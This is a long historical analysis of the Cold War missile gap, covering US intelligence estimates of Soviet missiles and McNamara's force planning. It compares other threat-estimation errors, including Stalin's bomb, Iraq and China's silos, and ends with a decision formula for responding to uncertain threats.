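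Dulles, who briefed Kennedy in July 1960, could not have told him that there was no missile gap, because nobody in Washington yet knew that the Soviets had only a handful of ICBMs. Stoertz notes that the forecast of 140 to 200 launchers had barely changed by the time of the election. The American plans that Symington described in 1958 called for 65 Atlases in 1961, so a candid briefing could have left Kennedy expecting a Soviet lead of two or three to one. He should also have learned from it that the agencies no longer believed in a crash program and disagreed about the numbers. According to a memorandum in the CIA's files, Dulles gave only a general answer when Kennedy and his running mate, Lyndon Johnson, each asked what would replace the U-2. Kennedy can fairly be criticised for treating a disputed forecast as settled, but the evidence does not show that he was lying.

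In February 1961 his new secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, or that if there was one it favoured the United States. McNamara was right, but the official estimates did not yet support him. In the note he dictated that month, Kent admitted that the agencies did not know how many ICBMs the Soviets had. Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that the White House could not explain McNamara's remarks away.

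### Satellites, an explosion and a spy

Corona was a secret CIA program to photograph the Soviet Union from space. It first succeeded in August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt, when one satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights over the country. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's and did not immediately settle whether there was a missile gap. The next successful mission, in December, was the first to photograph an ICBM site.

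To show that the Soviets had few missiles, analysts needed to see nearly everywhere missiles could be. The first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, was about twice as bulky as an Atlas. It needed a large fixed base and could travel long distances only by rail, so analysts could concentrate on places near railway lines. As Corona's coverage improved in 1961, they found that some suspected sites had nothing to do with ICBMs and that the Soviets had barely started building at others.

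Analysts were also beginning to understand why there might be so few SS-6s. On 24 October 1960 a new type of missile exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam. Clandestine sources later reported that the blast had killed or injured hundreds. Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. From these reports, unusual flights to Tyuratam and the test launches of early 1961, CIA analysts worked out that the Soviets were developing a second generation of ICBMs. The first of these, the SS-7, used fuel that could be stored in the missile, and it needed far less ground equipment. If the Soviets expected to have the SS-7 soon, they had little reason to build many SS-6s.

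Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, first met British and American intelligence officers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax. Khrushchev wanted people to think he had a huge ICBM program, but it hardly existed. Penkovsky also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, because the whole economy was working towards that goal.

The June 1961 estimate still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, although a footnote cited a reliable clandestine source, probably Penkovsky, who had reported senior Soviet officers dismissing talk of hundreds of ICBMs. The agencies wrote that they could not tell whether they had failed to confirm any sites because their coverage was poor or because the Soviets had built very few. Their caution was reasonable, since they had one man's account of what his superiors had said. The new photographs soon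 supported him. A memorandum from that summer, in the State Department's published records, calls the June figure "probably too high" and traces it to the belief that the Soviets had been steadily deploying their first-generation missile for several years.

On 21 September the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to their estimate of Soviet missile strength, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now counted 10 to 25 launchers and expected little increase in the coming months. They concluded that in 1958 the Soviets had decided to deploy only a small number of first-generation missiles and to press on with the next generation. Even the new figure was too high. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) shows that by October 1963 the agencies had established that the Soviets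 had only ever deployed the SS-6 on four launchers at one complex.

### How large was the error?

The table compares each estimate for mid-1961 with the four launchers that the Soviets had then, leaving out the pads at the test range.

| Date of estimate | Main figure for mid-1961 | Army and Navy | Air Force | Main figure divided by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible, on about 250 launchers | no separate figure | no separate figure | about 60 |
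| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers | about 140 | 185 | 35 to 50 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 50 | 200 | about 38 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | "a few" | at least 120 | 13 to 25 |
| September 1961 (current strength) | 10 to 25 | no separate figure | dissented, expecting more | 3 to 6 |

The United States had roughly forty ICBMs in service by September 1961, though counts vary. That was fewer than called for in the plans that alarmed Symington in 1958, but still about ten times as many as the Soviet Union had.

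The forecasts for later years were less wrong. In February 1960 the agencies expected 350 to 450 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, four or five times the actual number of 91. The Soviets went on to build a large ICBM force, which American analysts underestimated later in the decade.

### Honest mistakes or interested ones?

Bird and Bird, who both spent their careers at the CIA, call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Stoertz largely agrees. He writes that the agencies shared their evidence, consulted outside experts and invited dissent, and that their estimates contributed to the missile gap crisis but did not cause it. He was defending work he had taken part in, and the CIA had requested his review for its director to use with the incoming Nixon administration.

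Kaplan puts more weight on interests. The Air Force wanted a large missile force of its own, Lanphier's employer wanted to build it, and Symington wanted to be president. Bird and Bird partly agree, observing that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to gain from a large enemy force.

Budget interests explain which agencies gave the higher estimates much better than they explain why the estimates were too high overall. From August 1960 the Air Force had the highest figure and the Army and Navy the lowest, which fits their budget interests. But the CIA had no missiles to buy, and its forecast was still 38 times too high. In February 1960 even the Army and Navy had accepted an estimate of 140 Soviet missiles. Kaplan himself writes that the CIA's sceptics never questioned the belief that the Soviets were out to attack the United States. In the years after Sputnik, people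 did not need a financial motive to believe this.

It was reasonable in 1960 to expect more than four launchers, but not to give a range as narrow as 140 to 200 when the evidence was so poor that Kent would have preferred to give no figure. An honest range would have run from almost none to several hundred, though military planners would have found it hard to use. The claims about extra tests and missiles in monasteries were worse, and were threat inflation by any definition. Symington repeated the claim about tests after a committee had failed to find them, and the bomber command's officers had no good evidence for the hidden missiles.

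In the spring of 1963 Kennedy asked his national security adviser for a history of the missile gap. That May a Pentagon official, Lawrence McQuade, sent his superior, Paul Nitze, a memorandum titled "But Where Did the Missile Gap Go?"

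## What did the United States build in response to the gaps?

When McQuade asked in 1963 where the missile gap had gone, the Soviet Union had about 90 ICBM launchers. The United States was building a force that would reach 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. The dates make it harder to attribute that force to the mistaken estimates, because most of the missile programs began before Sputnik, and the Kennedy administration planned most of the force after McNamara had concluded that the Soviets were behind.

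### Twenty bombers a month

Shortly after the Moscow rehearsals of 1955, Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott announced a 35% speed-up in B-52 production. TIME reported that Boeing had built about 30 of the bombers and was finishing one a week. Under the new schedule, the Air Force would have 500 by 1958 instead of 1959.

Defense Secretary Charles Wilson later raised the production target from 17 bombers a month to 20, though Boeing was still building only about six. According to TIME, he made the decision shortly before Symington's April 1956 hearings, so the testimony at those hearings cannot have caused it.

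The New Zealand newspaper the Press (1956) reported that LeMay asked for another $3.8 billion in June. Wilson was less alarmed. In the Press's *U.S. Air Force Budget* (1956), he argued that the B-52 had much better altitude and range than the Bison, and that without tankers the Bisons could reach only a limited number of American targets and return home.

In 1957 Wilson cut the target to 15 a month, saying that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production. He also said that Boeing was testing an improved B-52, so slower production would leave the Air Force with fewer of the old model, and that the new B-58 bomber might do some of the same work for less money. TIME found it harder to explain why Wilson had made the same cut to the target for KC-135 tankers, which the bombers needed and which were arriving at only two or three a month. The trade magazine Aviation Week attacked the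 slower production of both aircraft and accused Wilson of having "junked" the modernisation of the bomber force, according to a wire report in Papers Past's *U.S. Air Power Criticised*.

Wilson had already acted on his doubts when he left office that October, a month before the agencies formally lowered their forecast of 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The United States still ended up far ahead, with 555 B-52s by mid-1961 against about 150 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers. The Air Force had already learned the problems of haste with an earlier bomber, the B-47. *Post-World War II Bombers, 1945-1973* (Knaack, 1988) says the Air Force rushed the B-47 into production in an unsuitable form and then had to rework it.

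### Missiles begun before Sputnik

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964) dates the real start of the American ballistic missile program to 1954, when Atlas became a priority. In 1955 the Air Force added a second ICBM, Titan, in case Atlas failed. The Navy won approval for Polaris at the end of 1956.

Sputnik sped up this work. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programs that Washington started or accelerated at the same time. One was the shorter-range Thor. Wilson had halved production of Thor test missiles to two a month to save money, but three months later the National Security Council restored it to four, according to TIME's *Retreat from Pessimism*. The Navy brought Polaris forward by more than two years, and the first submarine went on patrol in November 1960. Minuteman, a smaller, solid-fuel ICBM that could be stored in an underground silo, received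 approval in February 1958. It was the only one of the four main missiles whose development began after Sputnik.

Eisenhower accepted faster programs but did not try to match the forecasts. The plans that alarmed Symington in 1958 called for 120 to 130 ICBMs in 1962. The first American unit entered service in 1959, and in 1961 McNamara expected to have 126 Atlases and Titans by mid-1962. After three years of public argument, the near-term total was still within the range Eisenhower's planners had intended, though additions and delays may have cancelled out.

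The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that a mistaken rush to build ICBMs brought these weapons sooner and left presidents only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The scare probably did speed up some missile programs. But Atlas, Titan and Polaris were already under way, and the Soviets had tested their own ICBM, so better intelligence would have delayed that danger rather than prevented it.

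### Kennedy's larger force

McNamara recommended a much larger force in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. The copy in the National Security Archive's *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961) is dated 23 September 1961, two days after the agencies cut their count of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. McNamara put the number at 25 to 50, so he had probably not yet used the new estimate. But he already described the Soviet build-up as "deliberately paced, not a crash program".

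The table compares his plan with the armed services' proposals. The last column draws on his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) and a planning paper at the National Security Archive.

| Missile | Mid-1961 | McNamara's plan for mid-1967 | Services' proposals for mid-1967 | Force in late 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 36 | 117 | 117 | retired |
| Titan | 6 | 114 | 132 | 54 |
| Minuteman | 0 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 1,000 |
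| Polaris | 80 | 656 | 720 | 656 |
| Total | 122 | 1,887 | 3,569 | 1,710 |

McNamara estimated that buying and operating the whole long-range nuclear force, including bombers, would cost $31.3 billion for fiscal 1963 to 1967. The services' version of the force would have cost $9.7 billion more. For fiscal 1963 he wanted 100 Minutemen in silos for $461 million and six Polaris submarines for $1,072 million. Each submarine carried 16 missiles, so each Polaris missile, including its share of the submarine, cost about $11 million, more than twice as much as a Minuteman.

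To judge how many missiles were enough, McNamara's staff listed between 1,350 and 2,200 Soviet targets for 1967 and calculated how many the surviving American weapons would destroy after a Soviet first strike. In the middle case, his force and the services' force each destroyed 79% of the industrial floor space in Soviet cities. He concluded that the extra $9.7 billion would buy "very little in terms of target destruction". That was true of cities, but less so of military targets. In the pessimistic case, his force destroyed 43% of the unprotected ICBM sites and the services' force destroyed 97%.

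In November, the *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reported that most of the Kennedy advisers who reviewed the plan thought the proposed forces were larger than purely military grounds could justify, especially given the newer intelligence. The Navy already had 29 Polaris submarines built or on order, enough to threaten about 150 cities, and the reviewers asked why it needed 41 to threaten 200. They also noted that McNamara was slowing the rate of purchases, since 600 Minutemen were already on order and he was asking for only 100 more in silos, while the Air Force wanted 600 more.

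### Why so many?

Fear raised by estimates of Soviet forces explains much of the haste in 1955 and after Sputnik. By late 1961, that fear could affect the American buildup only through forecasts of future Soviet forces. McNamara expected the Soviets to have 200 to 400 ICBMs in mid-1964, and even the Air Force's most pessimistic figures had the two sides level at about 850 each. The forecasts also affected his calculations because each new Soviet missile site was another target for American missiles.

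The list of Soviet targets did not determine the size of the American missile force. According to a 1963 critique of McNamara's plans, published by the Office of the Historian, the number of high-urgency Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750 over three annual plans, while the planned number of American ballistic missiles stayed close to 2,000. The justification for the missiles changed every year. In 1961 they were for attacking Soviet nuclear forces, in 1962 for limiting the damage to the United States if deterrence failed, and in 1963 mainly for guaranteeing that the Soviet Union would not survive a war it started.

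The critic guessed that McNamara had chosen the lowest numbers the services would accept, and other officials also described the process as a negotiation. In October 1961 an aide to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, wrote that military budgets "must be negotiated ones" (*Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*). The services also disagreed with one another. The Army and Navy chiefs backed only 100 Minutemen in silos for fiscal 1963. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Taylor had written after retiring from the Army that "a few hundred reliable and accurate missiles" and a shrinking bomber force would be enough. Bargaining helps explain why the total fell between a few hundred and the services' 3,569, but McNamara had enough power to refuse nearly half of what the services wanted.

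Domestic politics limited him as well. The 1963 critic thought 950 Minutemen would do almost as well as the 1,200 then planned, but decided not to press the point. The smaller force would have saved only $50 million in the coming year, and would have invited attacks from supporters of "Goldwaterism", the politics of Senator Barry Goldwater, a Republican who wanted a stronger nuclear force. Kennedy's advisers had noticed in 1961 that many Americans thought national security required ever more missiles, a belief Kennedy had encouraged in his own campaign.

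McNamara said he was hedging against a later Soviet build-up. On 5 December 1962 he told Kennedy that he would take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it", because the country could not risk having too few. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) prints the exchange. His 1961 memorandum suggests that spare factory capacity would have covered much of the risk more cheaply than finished missiles. In it he said that the United States would detect an unexpectedly large Soviet build-up in time to respond, and that he was expanding Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 a month.

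The 1963 critic also estimated how unlikely the worst case was. The argument for 1,200 Minutemen rather than 950 depended largely on six things going badly at once, including Soviet defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the reliability of American ones. If each had an even chance of going badly, the chance that all six would was one in 64. That figure assumes the six are independent. A Soviet government that spent heavily on missiles might well spend heavily on defences too, so the real chance could have been higher. But the critic thought an even chance was already generous for each bad outcome.

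In San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara publicly conceded that the United States had built more than it needed. He recalled that in 1961 the Soviets had few ICBMs but could have built many, and that the administration had no evidence that they planned to. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He also blamed a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry. Once a weapon worked, he said, there was pressure to deploy it "out of all proportion to the prudent level required". By his figures, American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, while 400 one-megaton weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry.

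The 1962 conversation supports his claim that uncertainty drove the decision. It fits less well with the idea of momentum, because he himself proposed doubling the requirement.

### The case for missiles that could survive

The United States would not necessarily have been safer without the new missiles. In 1961 McNamara pointed out that a country could have three times as many ICBMs as its rival and still have an inadequate deterrent if its missiles were unprotected and close together. Bombers at known airfields had the same weakness. In opposing the proposed B-70 bomber, McNamara (1962) objected that it would have needed warning to get off the ground, while Minuteman missiles were protected in silos and Polaris submarines could hide at sea.

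Survivable missiles also make intelligence errors less dangerous. If the enemy cannot find the submarines, it matters much less whether it has 50 ICBMs or 500. A president who knows the submarines will survive an attack has less reason to launch at the first warning, so Polaris eased the problem that the Bulletin attributes to the ICBM sprint. This argument is good for Polaris and fairly good for Minuteman, but much weaker for the early Atlases, which were exposed to attack and which the Air Force soon retired. It also doesn't settle how many submarines to build, as Kennedy's advisers saw when they asked about the last 12.

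### What the Soviets did

In the summer of 1962 Khrushchev began secretly sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union had few ICBMs but many shorter-range missiles that could reach much of the United States from Cuba. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, but that the missiles would also have evened out the balance of power.

Khrushchev's second motive was clearly connected to American superiority, but not necessarily to Kennedy's build-up. In mid-1961 the United States already had 80 Polaris missiles and several times as many heavy bombers as the Soviets. The first Minutemen went on alert only in October 1962, during the crisis. Khrushchev would have been far behind even if Kennedy had ordered nothing. He could no longer hide this, because the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, had publicly described the American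 lead in October 1961. Khrushchev may have been reacting as much to the exposure of his bluff as to the missiles Kennedy was ordering.

Over the next few years the Soviets built ICBMs quickly. By 1968 they had 858 to the Americans' 1,054, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. In 1961 McNamara had argued against building a force able to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because Soviet leaders would probably find it intolerable and an arms race might follow. He stopped short of building one, but the Soviets may not have realized that. In an interview years later, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he said they believed the United States had a first-strike strategy. He thought they were wrong, but acknowledged that some American bomber officers had wanted one and that a plan for it had existed.

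The kind of missile the Soviets built also offers some evidence of their motives. A later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* described the SS-11 as simple, cheap and too inaccurate to threaten Minuteman silos, which made it essentially a weapon for retaliating against cities. McNamara expected the Soviets to concentrate on it if they wanted to match the size of the American ICBM force. A state worried about an American first strike might well have chosen such a missile, but so might one that wanted a large force at low cost.

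There is also good evidence that the Soviets would have built a big force anyway. Penkovsky warned of one in April 1961, months before McNamara drew up his plan, and the Soviets were already developing their second generation of ICBMs. They kept building after the United States had settled on 1,054 ICBMs. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, remarked that the Soviets built up whether the Americans were building up or slowing down. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action Reaction" Arms Race Narrative* (2021) disputes the belief that American restraint leads rivals to hold back.

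The Soviets may have been reacting to American missiles, but they might still have built hundreds of their own if the United States had built none. It is harder to know whether a smaller American force would have led to a smaller Soviet one. The 1963 critic doubted that cutting 250 Minutemen would have much effect on Moscow unless Washington explicitly said it was reducing its goals. A force of a few hundred missiles, like the one Taylor had once proposed, would have been a better test, but the United States never tried it.

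## When were rivals underestimated, and which error costs more?

After forecasting too many Soviet missiles in the 1950s, US intelligence agencies forecast too few in the 1960s. American analysts have also underestimated rivals at other times. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb almost four years before the date they thought most likely. In 1991 inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than outsiders had believed. In 2021 satellite photographs showed China digging about 300 missile silos. These cases are the best argument against dismissing a warning just because it resembles the missile gap.

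### Stalin's bomb

In October 1946 American analysts expected the Soviets to develop an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that further work made the forecast more precise and less accurate. In July 1948 CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter sent President Truman the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1950 as a "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, and the Soviets tested their bomb five days later. According to Burr (2009), CIA analysts gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, more than two weeks after an American plane picked up radioactive traces of the test.

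The analysts had relied on prewar geological surveys, which looked like their hardest evidence and showed that the Soviet Union had little high-grade uranium ore. Then a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and 30 tons could yield up to 60 tons of metal. The analysts discounted the calcium evidence because they decided the Soviets could not have enough ore, but the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals.

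The analysts also used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets were at best where the Americans had been in December 1942, and they counted forward to January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. This mirror-imaging ignored two Soviet advantages. Spies had saved the Soviets a year or two, by Burr's account, and Soviet scientists already knew that a bomb could work.

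Hillenkoetter told Congress that the error was only "a few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date in his analysts' estimate, but not of the date they had called most probable.

The CIA soon made the opposite mistake. In August 1950 it estimated that the Soviets had 25 bombs they could use against the United States. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

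### The missiles that did come

By 1963 the agencies could count Soviet missile launchers accurately, and their forecasts for the next year or two were good. Their longer-term forecasts, which Garthoff compares with the outcomes, were much too low.

| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400 to 700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
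| October 1965 | 500 to 800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Some histories date the figure of 858 to 1968 rather than 1969, which would make the first error larger. Even the Air Force, which had given the highest forecasts during the missile gap, predicted no more than 900 launchers for mid-1970.

The agencies had reasoned from what they thought the Soviets needed. In the 1963 estimate, which the State Department has published, they judged that Moscow mainly wanted an effective deterrent and did not seem to be trying to match American numbers. They expected missile defence, space and the civilian economy to compete for the same money. The Soviets had also interrupted their ICBM deployment in 1962, so the agencies thought a moderate pace was likely. But the United States also said it wanted a deterrent, and it was building more than 1,000 ICBMs. Garthoff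 finds it hard to understand why the analysts thought the Soviets would settle for fewer.

The agencies had also underestimated the Soviets' shorter-range missiles while they were overestimating ICBMs. In 1960 they thought the Soviets needed 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States, but the Soviets built 709. American analysts cared most about weapons that could reach America, and they assumed Soviet planners had the same priorities.

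### Iraq's hidden program

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had not detected the formal, coordinated weapons program that United Nations inspectors found after the war. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) reports that the program had employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes an assessment that Iraq could have made its first weapon by 1993 if the war had not interrupted the work, two years earlier than analysts had thought.

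Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium at once. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) lists, among the components unknown before the war, parts for calutrons, which use large electromagnets to enrich uranium. The United States had used calutrons for its first bombs and later abandoned them for that purpose.

In 1990 the agencies wrongly took their failure to detect a nuclear weapons program as a sign that Iraq was far from a bomb. They had made the opposite mistake in 1960, when they failed to find Soviet missile bases but refused to see this as a sign that there were few. A failed search is weaker evidence when its target is easy to hide. Iraq could hide much of its program inside ordinary-looking factories, but the Soviets could not have hidden bases for 500 missiles that way.

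### China's silos

In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads and would at least double that number within ten years. In the summer of 2021, American researchers studying commercial satellite photographs found three new fields of missile silos in northern and western China. That November the Pentagon raised its forecast to at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. A year later it reported that China already had more than 400, so the doubling had taken about two years.

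China had kept a small nuclear force for decades, with about 20 ICBM silos. Forecasters had expected it to grow faster, but not to change so completely. The change surprised the public more than the government. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, remarked in 2021 that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along, but the Pentagon's own published forecast had been too low.

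China might not have had 300 new missiles to put in the silos. It could have left many silos empty and moved missiles between them, so that an attacker would have to aim at every one. In late 2025 the Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos.

### From Wohlstetter to Team B

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. In a 1974 article in Foreign Policy, Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, accused the American agencies of chronically underestimating Soviet missile deployments. An essay in the New York Review of Books replied that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the agencies' own "worst case". On ICBMs in the 1960s, the evidence favors Wohlstetter. The actual number exceeded the top of the range in every forecast in the table above.

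But Garthoff found that in every year from 1974 to 1986 the agencies overestimated how quickly the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. He thinks the earlier low forecasts were partly responsible, because the unexpected size of the Soviet force led officials to reconsider Soviet aims.

In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush agreed to let outside experts examine the secret evidence and write a rival estimate, which his predecessor had refused to do. The panel on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Most of its members were chosen from people who already thought the agencies were complacent. They concluded that the Soviets were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

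Team B predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It denied that the civilian economy was holding back Soviet strategic forces, at a time when Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. There was no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines without using sound, and Team B treated the lack of evidence as ominous. Garthoff concludes that "virtually all" of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. He had long opposed Pipes's view of Soviet strategy, but the bomber count does not depend on his opinions.

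The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) defends Team B for exposing faults in the CIA's methods, including mirror-imaging. The agencies did make that mistake in the 1960s, when they assumed the Soviets would be satisfied with a modest deterrent. Team B was right to criticize the old method, but that did not make its own figures correct.

The estimates of missile accuracy had the largest consequences. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. In 1974 the agencies estimated a radius of about 470 metres for the newest Soviet ICBMs, and after a Team B panel challenged them, they generally assumed about 400. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet records to show that the true figure was 650 to 700 metres, so the agencies had overestimated the missiles' accuracy even before the panel's challenge. They estimated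 220 to 280 metres for the improved versions that followed, but the Soviet figure was 350 to 430.

An error of that size matters a great deal when the target is a missile silo. Assume that a warhead destroys any silo within 300 metres and that no missiles fail in flight. Two warheads then have an 86% chance of destroying a silo if half of all warheads land within 250 metres of their target, but only a 54% chance if half land within 400 metres.

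In 1981 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could destroy 75 to 80% of the American Minuteman silos with two warheads each. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviets barely reached that capability in 1991. Meanwhile, fear of a "window of vulnerability" helped justify a new generation of American missiles. Garthoff attributes the agencies' mistake mainly to Soviet flight tests in 1977 and 1978 that went better than expected, rather than to Team B's arguments. Even so, Team B had encouraged people to believe the higher figures.

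### Iraq again, and Russia

The discovery of Iraq's nuclear program in 1991 influenced American estimates for more than a decade. According to the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, the official American inquiry into the errors in those estimates, analysts reasonably suspected that Iraq was still hiding weapons, but over time the suspicion "hardened into a presumption". When Iraq said that some aluminium tubes were for rockets, most agencies treated the explanation as a cover story for uranium enrichment, even though the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. The commission describes the result as a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

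The agencies dropped their doubts about Iraq's weapons only late. The Carnegie Endowment quotes an assessment from before the October 2002 estimate that there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. In October the agencies judged that Iraq was making chemical weapons again and probably had up to 500 tons. They also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear program and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. After the invasion, investigators found no significant chemical stockpile and no attempt since 1991 to rebuild the nuclear program.

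The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. The agencies' errors were therefore separate from the administration's public claims, which exaggerated even these estimates. Britain's Iraq Inquiry found a similar sequence in London, where the surprise of 1991 led analysts to estimate Iraq's potential on a "worst case" basis.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officials feared that Kyiv might fall within days. Cirincione (2022) argues in *Are US threat assessments outpacing the military threats America actually faces?* that analysts gave too much weight to Russia's superiority in weapons and troops and too little to morale, leadership and corruption. Russia's quick seizure of Crimea in 2014 may have made its army look better than it was. Although American intelligence overestimated Russia's army, it correctly warned that Russia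 would invade, when several European governments doubted it.

### Are these cases typical?

People remember the most dramatic intelligence failures, which may not be typical. Alex Bollfrass, a security researcher, compared American, British and German estimates of other countries' nuclear programs during the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time. When analysts were wrong, they usually underestimated how advanced a program was. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, which makes the overestimate of Iraq's program in 2003 a rare exception.

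Garthoff's figures for Soviet strategic weapons show almost the reverse. Between 1974 and 1986, the agencies initially expected 10 of 17 new or modernised systems to appear earlier or in larger numbers than they did, and underestimated only one. The difference may arise because a secret nuclear program can go unnoticed until somebody finds it, while analysts who can already see a missile program have to guess how fast it will grow. Neither record shows how often warnings are exaggerated in general.

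Even counting the errors is difficult. Smith admitted in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that when people asked him how accurate the agencies had been, his answer was usually "vague and unconvincing". Twenty years of estimates contained at least 25,000 judgements, and many were hedged too heavily to mark as simply right or wrong.

Underestimates can also be easier to discover than overestimates. A nuclear test exposes an underestimate at once, but an overestimate may stay hidden until an archive opens, and officials have little reason to publicize it. From 1976 to 1983 the CIA thought Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5% a year. When its analysts cut the figure to about 2%, administration spokesmen stopped mentioning the subject.

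### When is it worth responding?

A government often has to act before it knows whether a threat is real. Let *p* be the probability that it is real, *U* the loss from ignoring a real threat, and *O* the loss from responding to a false one. Assume for now that a response removes the whole danger if the threat is real. Ignoring the warning then has an expected loss of *pU*, and responding has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*O*. The government should respond when

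*p* > *O* / (*U* + *O*)

If *U* is 10 and *O* is 1, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9%. If *O* is 5, it is 33%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure a lost war and a wasted weapons program precisely on the same scale. But they show why a government might sensibly prepare for something that will probably never happen.

According to Garthoff, intelligence officers sometimes leaned towards the worst plausible case because they believed an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". They were assuming that *O* was small. In Iraq in 2003, the response to an overestimate was an invasion, and the war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

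Underestimates vary just as much in the harm they do, so neither kind of error is always worse. The low ICBM forecasts of the 1960s did the United States limited military harm, because it had built a large force anyway and still had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviets' 6,000 in 1980. Underestimating Iraq's nuclear program in 1990 could have been disastrous if Saddam Hussein had waited to invade Kuwait until he had a bomb.

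Unequal losses can justify a cautious response, but not a change to the estimate. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that a threat is real. If *U* is 10, that justifies a response with an *O* of 1, but not one with an *O* of 5. If an analyst reports 40% to be safe, the government will choose both. The formula already accounts for the danger of ignoring a real threat, so the analyst has counted it twice. An honest estimate also lets officials use the same probability for several decisions.

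Those decisions can have very different thresholds. Collecting more intelligence might have an *O* of 0.1, which would make it worthwhile at a probability of only 1%. It can also change the estimate before the government commits to anything larger, as satellite photographs did in 1961. Funding research might have an *O* of 1. Waiving safety tests on a weapon, as some Americans now propose because of China, might have an *O* of 5 or more, because the untested weapon could kill the wrong people even if the rival was never ahead.

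Waiving tests also violates the formula's assumption, because an untested weapon can do harm even when the threat is real. Suppose the weapon would prevent 80% of the loss *U*, but its failures would add a loss of 3 in a real conflict. The benefit of responding to a real threat then falls from 10 to 5 (8 − 3). With *O* still at 5, the threshold rises from 33% to 50%. If the failures add a loss of 8 or more, waiving the tests is a mistake however likely the threat is.

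The formula also assumes that responding does not change the probability of the threat. Suppose that probability is 20% and ignoring a real threat would cause a loss of 10, so the expected loss from doing nothing is 2. If a response would reduce the loss from a real threat to 4 but cause a loss of 1 if the threat was false, its expected loss would be 1.6, and the government should respond. But if the response frightened the rival into arming and raised the probability to 40%, its expected loss would be 2.2, and doing nothing would be better.

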